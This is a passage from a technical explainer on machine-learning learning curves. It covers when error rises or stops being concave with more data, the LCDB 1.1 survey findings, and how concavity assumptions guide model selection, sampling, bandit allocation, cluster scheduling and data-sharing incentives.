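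| Training examples | Chance that the set contains an $a$ | Loss on $b$ if it contains one $a$ | Expected loss, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.81 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.68 | 0.878 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 1.014 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.007 | 0.876 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.00008 | 0.817 |

The chance of drawing an $a$ grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the damage it does shrinks only slowly until about a hundred copies of $b$ outweigh it. The expected loss therefore rises by 24% before falling, even though training and testing use the same loss and the learner fits only one constant.

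Loog and colleagues prove that for every training size, there is some data source for which one more example makes a linear model worse on average, whether the model minimises the squared loss, the absolute loss or the hinge loss used in support vector machines. They also found a sawtooth curve for the absolute loss, and a case in which penalising large coefficients, the usual remedy, made a monotone curve non-monotone. Their data sources are artificial, and the result does not show how often real data resemble them.

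An error curve that sometimes rises does not contradict the classical rates for excess error, because those rates are upper bounds. The bounds fall as data grows, but the error can still rise at times while staying below them.

A learner can also get worse because it started with a lucky guess. In an example from Viering and Loog, a learner estimates the probability of heads for a fair coin and begins by treating every probability as equally likely. Its first prediction is 50%, which is correct, with a log loss of 0.693. After one toss it predicts either 1/3 or 2/3, and the expected loss rises to 0.752. The loss reaches 0.765 after two tosses and then slowly returns to 0.693. Averaged over coins of every possible bias, the same learner's expected loss never rises.

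### Learners with a guarantee

Some learners are monotone on any data. Loog and colleagues prove this for estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, provided the data are bounded. The same is true of a classifier that memorises the majority label for each case it has seen and gives a default answer for the rest.

For learners that are not monotone on their own, *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) introduces algorithms that wrap around the existing learner. One keeps the old model until a model trained on more data does significantly better on validation data, which makes each individual curve monotone with high probability. Viering and Loog note that it may learn more slowly. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) gives algorithms that are monotone with high probability and whose excess error still shrinks at the usual rates.

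Theorists had also conjectured that no classifier could both approach the best possible error on every source of data and never get worse on average as training data is added. Pestov (2021) disproved this by constructing such a classifier in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*. Viering and Loog report a later proof that any classifier can be converted into one whose expected error never rises.

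None of these repairs guarantees concavity. A learner that keeps its old model until it finds a clearly better one improves in steps, so its learning curve is monotone but not concave.

A few estimators are guaranteed to have diminishing returns. In *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Sellke and Yin (2025) study maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution that makes the observed data most probable. They assume the true distribution belongs to the family being fitted. For bell-shaped data with unknown spread, and for a family that includes random waiting times, they prove that each new example lowers the expected log loss by strictly less than the one before. GPT-5.2 Pro found the proofs, and Sellke and Yin checked them.

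For the average length of random waiting times, the excess log loss after $n$ observations is

$$\psi(n)-\ln n+\frac{1}{n-1}$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a smooth function close to $\ln n$. The excess is 0.730 after two observations, 0.324 after three, 0.203 after four and 0.147 after five, so the gains are 0.41, 0.12 and 0.06. The proof rewrites the curve as a sum of decaying exponentials with positive weights, the same construction that turned mixtures of exponentials into power laws.

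Loog and colleagues had earlier proved that estimates of a normal distribution's spread can get worse with more data if the data are not normally distributed. Sellke and Yin's theorem rules this out when they are, but in practice a model's assumptions are rarely exactly true.

### Peaks

A peak is a stretch of the learning curve where the error rises with more data and then falls again. In neural networks it is also called sample-wise double descent, because the error descends twice. Researchers described it in 1989 for a linear classifier fitted by least squares. It usually arises because the training set has about as many examples as the model has coefficients.

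Linear regression on $d$ independent, bell-shaped inputs shows why. With fewer than $d$ examples, infinitely many lines fit the data perfectly, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. With exactly $d$ examples only one fit passes through every point, and it has to absorb all the noise, often with enormous coefficients. With more examples the noise starts to cancel. If the true coefficients' squares add up to $s$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected excess error is

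$$\left(1-\frac nd\right)s+\frac{\sigma^2 n}{d-n-1}\quad(n<d-1),\qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\quad(n>d+1)$$

For 100 inputs, $s=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, this gives:

| Training examples | Excess squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 70 | 0.54 |
| 90 | 1.10 |
| 99 to 101 | Infinite |
| 110 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

The curve is convex again beyond the peak, so this kind of violation occurs in a predictable place. Sellke and Yin's guarantee for Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions likewise starts only above $d+1$ examples, because the expected loss is infinite below that.

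A well-chosen penalty on large coefficients removes the peak. Viering and Loog cite a proof of this for data with the same spread in every direction, but warn that performance is very sensitive to the size of the penalty.

### Dips

In a dip, the error rises with more data and never recovers, so the learner does best with a limited training set. Viering and Loog attribute this to the combination of a type of model that cannot represent the true pattern and a learner that optimises something other than the score being plotted.

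The nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each case to the class with the closest average, is a simple example. Suppose half of all cases belong to class A and are at 0. The other half belong to class B, with 90% of them at 1 and 10% at −20. The best single boundary lies between 0 and 1 and misclassifies only the cases at −20, for an error rate of 5%.

With one training example per class, the example of B is usually typical, so the classifier finds that boundary. Its expected error is 9%. With more examples, the estimated average of B approaches the true average, which the outliers at −20 pull below zero. The classifier then places class B on the wrong side of A and misclassifies every typical B, which makes the error 45%. The expected error is 12.6% with two examples per class, 31% with ten and 44% with a hundred.

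Viering and Loog list similar reports from practice. In active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, training on a selected part of the data often gives higher accuracy than training on all of it. Adding data from a related task can also hurt performance on the task of interest. If a learner's error approaches the best possible error as data grows, any drop in accuracy is temporary.

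### Sudden drops

Error can also stay flat and then fall abruptly, which physicists and many machine-learning theorists call a phase transition. Viering and Loog built a case with 100 features, 99 of them pure noise. The remaining feature equals the label, +1 or −1, divided by 100. With fewer than 100 examples, least squares can hardly use this weak signal, because combinations of the noise features fit the labels equally well. At 100 examples, only the true rule fits, and the error drops to zero.

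Theory predicts similar jumps for perceptrons whose weights can take only two values. Those results describe an idealised limit of very large networks and datasets, and the theorists expected real transitions to be more gradual. Unlike peaks and dips, sudden drops in error break concavity but not monotonicity, because the learner never gets worse. The same is true of slow starts in reinforcement learning.

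### How Yan and colleagues test for violations

Yan and colleagues built LCDB 1.1 to measure how often such failures occur on real data. Most of its 265 classification datasets are tables of measurements, not images or text. The main analysis uses a curated set of 72 that excludes very easy problems.

Their test of convexity works on each error curve as follows:

1. Apply the straight-line test for curvature to every set of three training sizes, and find the set in which the middle error lies furthest above the line. If it never lies above, the curve is convex.
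2. Calculate the same gap separately for each of the 25 repeats (random splits of the data), and use a paired t-test to check whether the gaps are larger than noise would explain.
3. Divide the 5% significance level by the number of sets of three. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it compensates for having searched for the worst case.

A curve measured from 16 to 8,192 examples has 73 points and 62,196 sets of three, so the correction lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.00008%. With 25 repeats, the gap has to exceed about six times its standard error. The monotonicity test compares pairs of sizes, and there are only 2,628 of these, so it needs a gap of about five standard errors. A curve that passes the concavity test has therefore shown no clear violation, but it may still not be concave. However, the 25 repeats reuse the same examples and are not fully independent, so their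 differences look somewhat more certain than they are.

### What LCDB 1.1 found

The table gives the share of curves with each shape. LCDB 1.0 used unscaled features, and Yan and colleagues filled in its missing sizes by interpolation so they could run the same tests on it.

| Shape of the error curve | LCDB 1.1, unscaled features | LCDB 1.1, min-max scaling | LCDB 1.1, standardised | LCDB 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
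| Rises somewhere | 11.1% | 11.2% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| Not convex | 10.3% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 5.7% |
| Either (ill-behaved) | 14.3% | 13.5% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Peak | 4.4% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Dip | 7.1% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 4.6% |

On all 265 datasets with unscaled features, the shares were almost the same, at 14.4% ill-behaved and 10.8% not convex. Only 3.2% of the curves never rose and still failed the convexity test (the difference between the first and third rows), so most clear violations come from learners that get worse with more data at some point.

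Yan and colleagues write that they dropped quadratic discriminant analysis because its results were not reproducible. But their published figure of 14.3% ill-behaved curves is the average of their per-learner figures only if they include quadratic discriminant analysis. Without it, 12.6% of the curves are ill-behaved and 9.0% are not convex.

The violations are concentrated in a few learners. These are the shares on the 72 curated datasets with unscaled features, where 1.4% is a single dataset:

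| Learner | Ill-behaved | Rises somewhere | Not convex | Peak | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, sigmoid version | 65.3% | 61.1% | 33.3% | 2.8% | 56.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.6% | 43.1% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 1.4% |
| Small neural network | 29.2% | 18.1% | 26.4% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Ridge classifier | 20.8% | 18.1% | 20.8% | 13.9% | 4.2% |
| Naive Bayes, Gaussian version | 20.8% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 2.8% | 19.4% |
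| Logistic regression | 4.2% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Single decision tree | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sigmoid support vector machine was ill-behaved on 58.1% of all 265 datasets, compared with 1.5% to 3.4% for single trees and for ensembles, such as random forests and gradient boosting, that combine the predictions of many trees. Seven of the 23 learners account for about 80% of the ill-behaved curves on the curated datasets. Neither single decision trees nor gradient boosting had an ill-behaved curve on those datasets, which suggests that the tests for monotonicity and convexity rarely raise false alarms. The test for dips makes fewer comparisons and so has a milder correction for multiple comparisons, which is why a decision tree can show a dip on one dataset without counting as ill-behaved.

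The peaks of linear discriminant analysis appear where theory predicts, when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of features. The survey misses the peak on about 15% of the curated datasets, because these have fewer than 16 features and the peak comes before the smallest training size.

Many of the small neural network's peaks occur at the same training sizes on different datasets because of how training divides the examples into batches. At some sizes the last batch contains only one or a few examples, which disturbs the fit. With batches of 200, for example, a training set of 401 leaves one example over. These violations affect anyone using that software with those settings, but they come from the implementation and are weak evidence about how neural networks learn. The network also had a few sudden drops, which Yan and colleagues identified by eye because they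 had no formal test for them.

### Feature scaling

Features measured in very different units can make training unstable, so developers often rescale them first. Min-max scaling maps each feature onto the range from 0 to 1, while standardising gives each one a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Scaling the features makes ill-behaved curves much less common for a few learners. Standardising cut the neural network's share of ill-behaved curves from 29.2% to 6.9%, and min-max scaling cut the ridge classifier's from 20.8% to 5.6%. Scaling made no real difference to linear discriminant analysis, whose predictions provably do not depend on the scale of the features. Min-max scaling raised the nearest-centroid classifier's share from 5.6% to 18.1%.

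The overall fall from 14.3% to 11.2% with standardised features slightly overstates the benefit. Two versions of naive Bayes can't handle negative numbers, so they produced no curves on standardised data, but the average counts them as 0%. For the other 21 learners, the share fell from 15.1% to 12.2%.

### How far the survey's results reach

Yan and colleagues present their results as a correction to LCDB 1.0, which concluded that "the large majority of learning curves is, largely, well-behaved". The older analysis compared only neighbouring training sizes, so it could miss a slow rise spread over several of them. It also treated geometrically spaced sizes as evenly spaced. An exponential curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, so the analysis could flag a concave accuracy curve as non-concave. The new database has four times as many training sizes per doubling.

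Both conclusions can be true, since about 86% of the curves in LCDB 1.1 show no significant violation. The newer result matters most to someone who has already chosen a learner, because assuming concavity is fairly safe for a random forest but risky for a sigmoid support vector machine.

Ill-behaved curves also matter for forecasting because they have far larger fitting errors, and the error grows with the size of the violation. The log-sigmoid MMF4 can follow a sudden drop, but not a peak or a dip.

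Every learner in the survey ran with its software's default settings. Yan and colleagues argue that these defaults are reasonable and widely used, and they leave tuned learners to future work because the database had already taken 600,000 hours of processor time. Tuning would probably remove many of the peaks, because the right penalty works well in theory. It is less likely to remove dips, which come from a mismatch between what the learner optimises and what the test measures.

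The length of a curve also affects its classification. A curve counts as dipping if its error at the largest available training size is significantly higher than at some smaller size. A curve that would recover with more data can therefore be classed as dipping, and one whose error would rise later can be classed as well-behaved.

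## What can be decided from concavity alone?

If a curve is concave, no later marginal return can exceed the last one observed, whatever formula the curve follows. Suppose a model reaches 75% accuracy with 2,000 training examples and 80% with 4,000. The last 2,000 examples added 2.5 points per thousand, so no later thousand can add more, and accuracy at 8,000 examples cannot exceed 80 + 4 × 2.5 = 90%. Reaching 89% will take at least 3,600 examples beyond the first 4,000. If accuracy also never falls, it will lie between 80% and 90% at 8,000 examples. The three formulas fitted earlier all predict between 82.9% and 86.0%.

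The limit loosens quickly as the line is extended. By 12,000 examples the line reaches 100% and no longer rules out any accuracy. Measurement noise loosens the limit further. If each measurement could be off by one percentage point, the steepest line compatible with the data rises from 74% to 81%, and the limit at 8,000 examples becomes 95%.

### Dropping weak candidates

A loose upper limit is often enough to reject a model. Cross-validation usually trains every candidate several times on most of the data, even candidates with no chance of winning. Mohr and van Rijn (2021), in *Fast and Informative Model Selection using Learning Curve Cross-Validation*, give an example of the waste: on one dataset a linear support vector machine has an error of 48% with 4,000 examples and with 90,000, but the larger run takes almost 50 times as long. Their alternative, learning-curve cross-validation, tests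 each candidate as follows:

1. Train on 64 examples, then 128, 256 and so on, with several random samples at each size, and calculate a confidence interval for the average error.
2. Draw a line from the worst plausible error at the previous size to the best plausible error at the current one, and extend it to the full dataset. If the line ends above the error of the best candidate so far, drop this one.
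3. If a fitted power law predicts that the candidate will match the best one, skip straight to the full dataset.
4. Otherwise, continue with the next size.

The power law appears only in step 3, where a wrong prediction wastes time but cannot eliminate a good candidate. The method also checks whether any convex error curve passes through all the intervals. If none does, it returns to the previous size and takes more measurements.

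Each training set is twice the size of the one before, so the smaller sets together contain about as many examples as the largest. If training time grows at least in proportion to the data, the method takes at most twice as long as ordinary cross-validation.

In practice, Mohr and van Rijn's method was usually faster than cross-validation. They used it to search through 200 random combinations of preprocessing and classifier on each of 67 datasets. On average, the search took 83% as long as with fivefold cross-validation and 65% as long as with tenfold. The chosen model's error was within 1.5 percentage points of that of cross-validation's choice in 90% of cases, and within 1 point in 83%. Some of the larger losses came from a five-minute time limit, which cut off good candidates that the method had neither dropped nor sent straight to the full dataset. Mohr and van Rijn suggest that others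 came from non-convex curves, but they do not say how many.

They tested the assumption and found that the large majority of the dataset-size curves they examined were convex. They left out training-run curves because the evidence for those was less clear. The later survey by Yan and colleagues broadly supports their finding on dataset-size curves.

A peak in the error is the most dangerous violation of concavity for this method. In the earlier linear-regression example, the excess error rises from 0.54 with 70 examples to 1.10 with 90. A line through those two points predicts an excess error of about 4.2 with 200 examples, but the true value is 0.10. A candidate tested at those sizes would therefore look very poor, even though it would perform well with 200 examples.

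### When to stop adding data

Provost, Jensen and Oates proposed progressive sampling in 1999 for a single learner with more data than it needs. The learner trains on larger and larger samples until its accuracy stops improving. This stopping rule depends on concavity, because an S-shaped curve may look flat at first and rise later.

The sample sizes should grow by a constant factor. Suppose 10,000 examples are enough and training time is proportional to sample size. Increasing the sample by 100 at a time means training on 505,000 examples in total, whereas doubling from 100 to 12,800 takes 25,500. *Improving Progressive Sampling via Meta-Learning on Learning Curves* shortens the process further by using the first four samples to find similar curves from earlier problems and predicting the stopping point from those curves.

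Most teams should stop before the curve is flat, because data and computing time cost money. If a point of accuracy is worth $v$ and an example costs $c$, then $n$ examples bring a net benefit of

$$v f(n)-c\,n$$

When $f$ is concave, so is this difference, and it is largest where $v f'(n)=c$. Each additional example is worth more than it costs before that point and less after it.

Meek, Thiesson and Heckerman (2002), in *The Learning-Curve Sampling Method Applied to Model-Based Clustering*, apply this rule to training time. They ask the user how long a 1% improvement is worth waiting for. If the answer is an hour, training on larger samples stops when the expected gain falls below 1% per hour. The rule needs a concave learning curve and a training time per extra example that does not fall as the sample grows. They report that both conditions held roughly in their problems, and that the method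 trained models about ten times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy on three real datasets. If the rule used the price of labels instead of training time, a bulk discount could break the second condition even with a concave curve.

They also point out that the rule may stop one step late but never early. With doubling, one step can be expensive. Suppose a point of accuracy is worth $10,000, a label costs $5, and accuracy follows the earlier power law with a 90% ceiling:

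| Examples | Accuracy | Value of the gain from the last step | Cost of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 75.9% | – | – |
| 4,000 | 80.0% | $41,400 | $10,000 |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | $29,300 | $20,000 |
| 16,000 | 85.0% | $20,700 | $40,000 |

The best stopping point is about 7,400 examples. A team that knows only that the curve is concave cannot tell at 8,000 that it has passed this point, because the next doubling could still add up to 5.9 points of accuracy, worth $58,600. It buys another 8,000 labels and loses $19,300. Buying smaller batches near the end would reduce the loss.

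### Sharing effort among tasks

Suppose a team divides a fixed number of examples among several tasks to get the highest total accuracy. If another thousand examples would add 3 points to one task and 1 point to another, moving some examples from the second task to the first raises the total. At the best division, one more example would therefore add the same accuracy to every task that has any examples, and no more than that to a task that has none. If two tasks follow power laws with exponent 0.5 and one has eight times the $b$ of the other, the task with the larger $b$ should get four times as many examples.

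If the learning curves are concave, any division of effort with equal marginal returns gives the highest total score, though without concavity it may give the lowest. For example, if two tasks each gain points equal to the square of the effort spent on them, splitting ten units evenly gives 25 + 25 = 50 points, while spending all ten on one task gives 100.

When effort comes in whole units, the same idea gives a simple procedure: always give the next unit to the task with the largest next gain. Here are two tasks, of which only A has diminishing returns:

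| Unit spent on the task | Points gained on A | Points gained on B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 15 |
| Fourth | 1 | 3 |

With three units, the procedure allocates them all to A and gains 14 points, but allocating them all to B would gain 18. The gap is wider with four units, where the procedure gains 15 points and the best plan, one unit on A and three on B, gains 26.

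If B's gains came in falling order (15, 3, 2, 1), the procedure would choose 15, 8 and 4, for a total of 27. Those are the three largest numbers in the table, so no other plan can do better. The same argument proves that the procedure is optimal whenever the curves are concave, because each task's gains then come in falling order and the largest remaining gain is always available next.

### When nobody knows the curves in advance

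The procedure requires knowing each task's next gain. A team choosing among untested options has to spend effort to learn these gains, and concavity then guarantees much less. Theorists study this as the "improving bandits" problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of $k$ options, and each option's reward increases the more often the player has picked it, with diminishing returns. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) shows that even with two options, every algorithm can lose a fixed share of the best possible reward, however long it plays.

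For example, suppose the player has 900 picks. Option A gives a reward of $n/900$ on its $n$th pick. Option B gives the same rewards as A for its first 300 picks and then stays at 1/3. Picking A every time gives a total of about 450. A player who happens to start with B learns of the difference only after 300 picks. It ends with about 250 whether it then switches to A or stays with B.

*Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) summarises the known limits for choosing among $k$ options. Up to a constant factor, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the reward from the best option, and no randomised one more than $1/\sqrt k$, which is a tenth for 100 options. These are worst-case limits, and Blum and colleagues prove better guarantees for curves that satisfy a stronger form of concavity.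 *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (2026) notes that an existing algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of the $1/\sqrt k$ limit for all concave curves, without knowing in advance how large the rewards will get.

*Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits* (2020) uses the same setting to choose among learning algorithms, where each pick runs one more hyperparameter trial for the chosen algorithm. It assumes that results improve concavely with the number of trials, but acknowledges that this may not always hold.

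### Schedulers that assign processors

Computing clusters often run many training jobs at once, and a scheduler decides how many processors each job gets. An even split wastes processors on jobs that have nearly finished improving. Zhang, Stafman and colleagues (2018), in *SLAQ*, describe a scheduler that predicts each job's progress from its loss curve. It fits one of two formulas, depending on the training method:

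$$\frac{1}{ak^2+bk+c}+d\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu^{k-b}+c$$

where $k$ is the number of iterations. The scheduler gives every job one processor core, and then each further core to the job with the largest predicted fall in loss. To compare jobs with different kinds of loss, it divides each fall by the largest one seen in that job.

In a test with 160 jobs, the average normalised loss was 73% lower than under a scheduler that shared cores evenly. The average time for a job to complete 90% of its loss reduction fell from 71 to 39 seconds. Predictions ten iterations ahead were off by less than 5%. Zhang and colleagues plotted the curves for common algorithms and found similar diminishing returns. They exclude some training with non-convex losses, including deep neural networks, because their formulas may predict it badly.

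Optimus extends the approach to deep networks. Peng, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Optimus*, fit the training loss with

$$\frac{1}{\beta_0k+\beta_1}+\beta_2$$

The fitted curve is POW4 with an exponent of 1, so it is convex whatever the data. The scheduler uses it to estimate how many more epochs each job needs before its loss stops improving. It then adds processors one at a time, placing each where it shortens the remaining time most for the resources it uses. On a cluster of 13 servers, jobs took on average 2.39 times as long under a fair-share scheduler as under this one.

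Peng and colleagues plotted the loss curves of nine jobs, which is some evidence for the formula, but they kept the learning rate fixed in all nine, and cutting the learning rate makes a loss curve fall faster again. They also restrict Optimus to well-tuned production models that converge reliably. For such models they use training loss as a substitute for accuracy on unseen data, which fails when a model overfits.

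Recent schedulers mostly avoid this question. *Prediction-Assisted Online Distributed Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Clusters* (2025) predicts the number of iterations from records of similar past jobs, without fitting a loss curve. *OAK* (2026) builds on Sia, a scheduler that measures how fast a job makes useful progress. OAK separately counts the time lost to saving and restarting jobs.

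*BOA Constrictor* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats each job as a fixed amount of work towards a target accuracy. Its scheduler assumes that adding processors gives diminishing returns, but needs no assumption about the learning curve. It cut average completion time by a factor of up to 1.6 on rented machines with the same budget.

Measured speeds sometimes violate even that assumption, so the scheduler replaces them with their concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above them. Suppose a job runs at speed 1.0 on one processor, 1.4 on two and 2.2 on three. If it spends half its time on one processor and half on three, it uses two on average and its average speed is 1.6, the envelope's value at two processors.

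The same repair does not work for a single learning curve. On task B's concave envelope, each of the first three units would add 6 points. A scheduler with three units would therefore put one on A and two on B, and gain 8 + 1 + 2 = 11 points, less than the uncorrected procedure gained.

### Paying for shared data

Economic models of data sharing use the stopping rule to predict how much data people will collect. In Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, several parties can train a model on their combined examples. Each wants high accuracy and pays a cost $c$ per example. Accuracy is zero up to some minimum dataset size and concave after that. Their running example is

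$$f(m)=A-2\sqrt{k/m}$$

where $m$ is the number of examples, $A$ the ceiling and $k$ the difficulty of the task. A party working alone collects until the slope equals $c$, which gives $m=k^{1/3}c^{-2/3}$ and a net benefit of $A-3(kc)^{1/3}$. With $A=0.9$, $k=10$ and $c=0.0001$, it collects 1,000 examples and reaches 70% accuracy. If $c$ exceeds $A^3/(27k)$, here 0.0027, the party collects nothing. (Karimireddy and colleagues print 3 in place of 27, which does not agree with their formula for the net benefit.)

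If everyone receives the model trained on the combined data, the value of one more example is the slope of the curve at the combined total. Ten such parties therefore stop collecting when they have 1,000 examples between them. If their costs differ, only the party with the lowest cost collects any examples.

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to give each party a model whose accuracy depends on its own contribution. Once a party has contributed the 1,000 examples it would collect alone, each further example raises its model's accuracy by slightly more than the example costs, until the party gets the full model. The ten parties in the example then contribute about 2,600 examples each, or 26,000 in total.

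These results depend on the assumed curve. Karimireddy and colleagues justify it with theoretical bounds and with Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, but they don't test it on data. The bounds are weak support because the actual curve may have a different shape. The scaling laws are better evidence, but they describe loss rather than accuracy.

### Slow starters

The rules above make their most serious mistakes on learners whose returns rise before they fall. In the earlier example with ten-token answers, accuracy on whole answers was 0.1% after 4 units of training and 1.3% after 8. The slope bound allows at most 18% after 64 units, but the true accuracy is 26%, so the rule would wrongly eliminate this model in favor of a rival certain to reach 20%. A team that stops as soon as one more example is not worth its price would never begin in Karimireddy and colleagues' model, because the first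 examples bring no accuracy. The model avoids this by including a check on whether the best possible total benefit is above zero.

Some slow starters have concave curves but are behind at first. Mohr and van Rijn give the example of extra trees, a classifier that was the best of a set of algorithms on a dataset about phishing websites when trained on all 10,000 examples, but the worst when trained on 1,000 or fewer. Successive halving, a popular method that drops the weakest candidates after each round and gives the rest more data, would eliminate it. The slope bound is safer because it also takes into account how fast a candidate is improving.

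Yan and colleagues measured this drawback of successive halving on two groups of five learners. In the group whose curves rarely crossed, the method almost always picked the best learner or the runner-up. In the group whose curves often crossed, it did so less often, and the error of the learner it picked was further from the best.

Hyperband reduces the risk of wrongly dropping a candidate by running successive halving several times with different starting amounts of data, so that some candidates get a larger first trial. Mohr and van Rijn suggest detecting curves that are not convex and switching off early elimination for them. A team can also apply the slope bound only above a minimum training size, or keep any candidate that misses the bound by a small margin. Each precaution takes extra training time. In learning-curve cross-validation, a search that never drops a candidate takes at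 most twice as long as ordinary cross-validation, while a wrongly dropped candidate may have been the best one.
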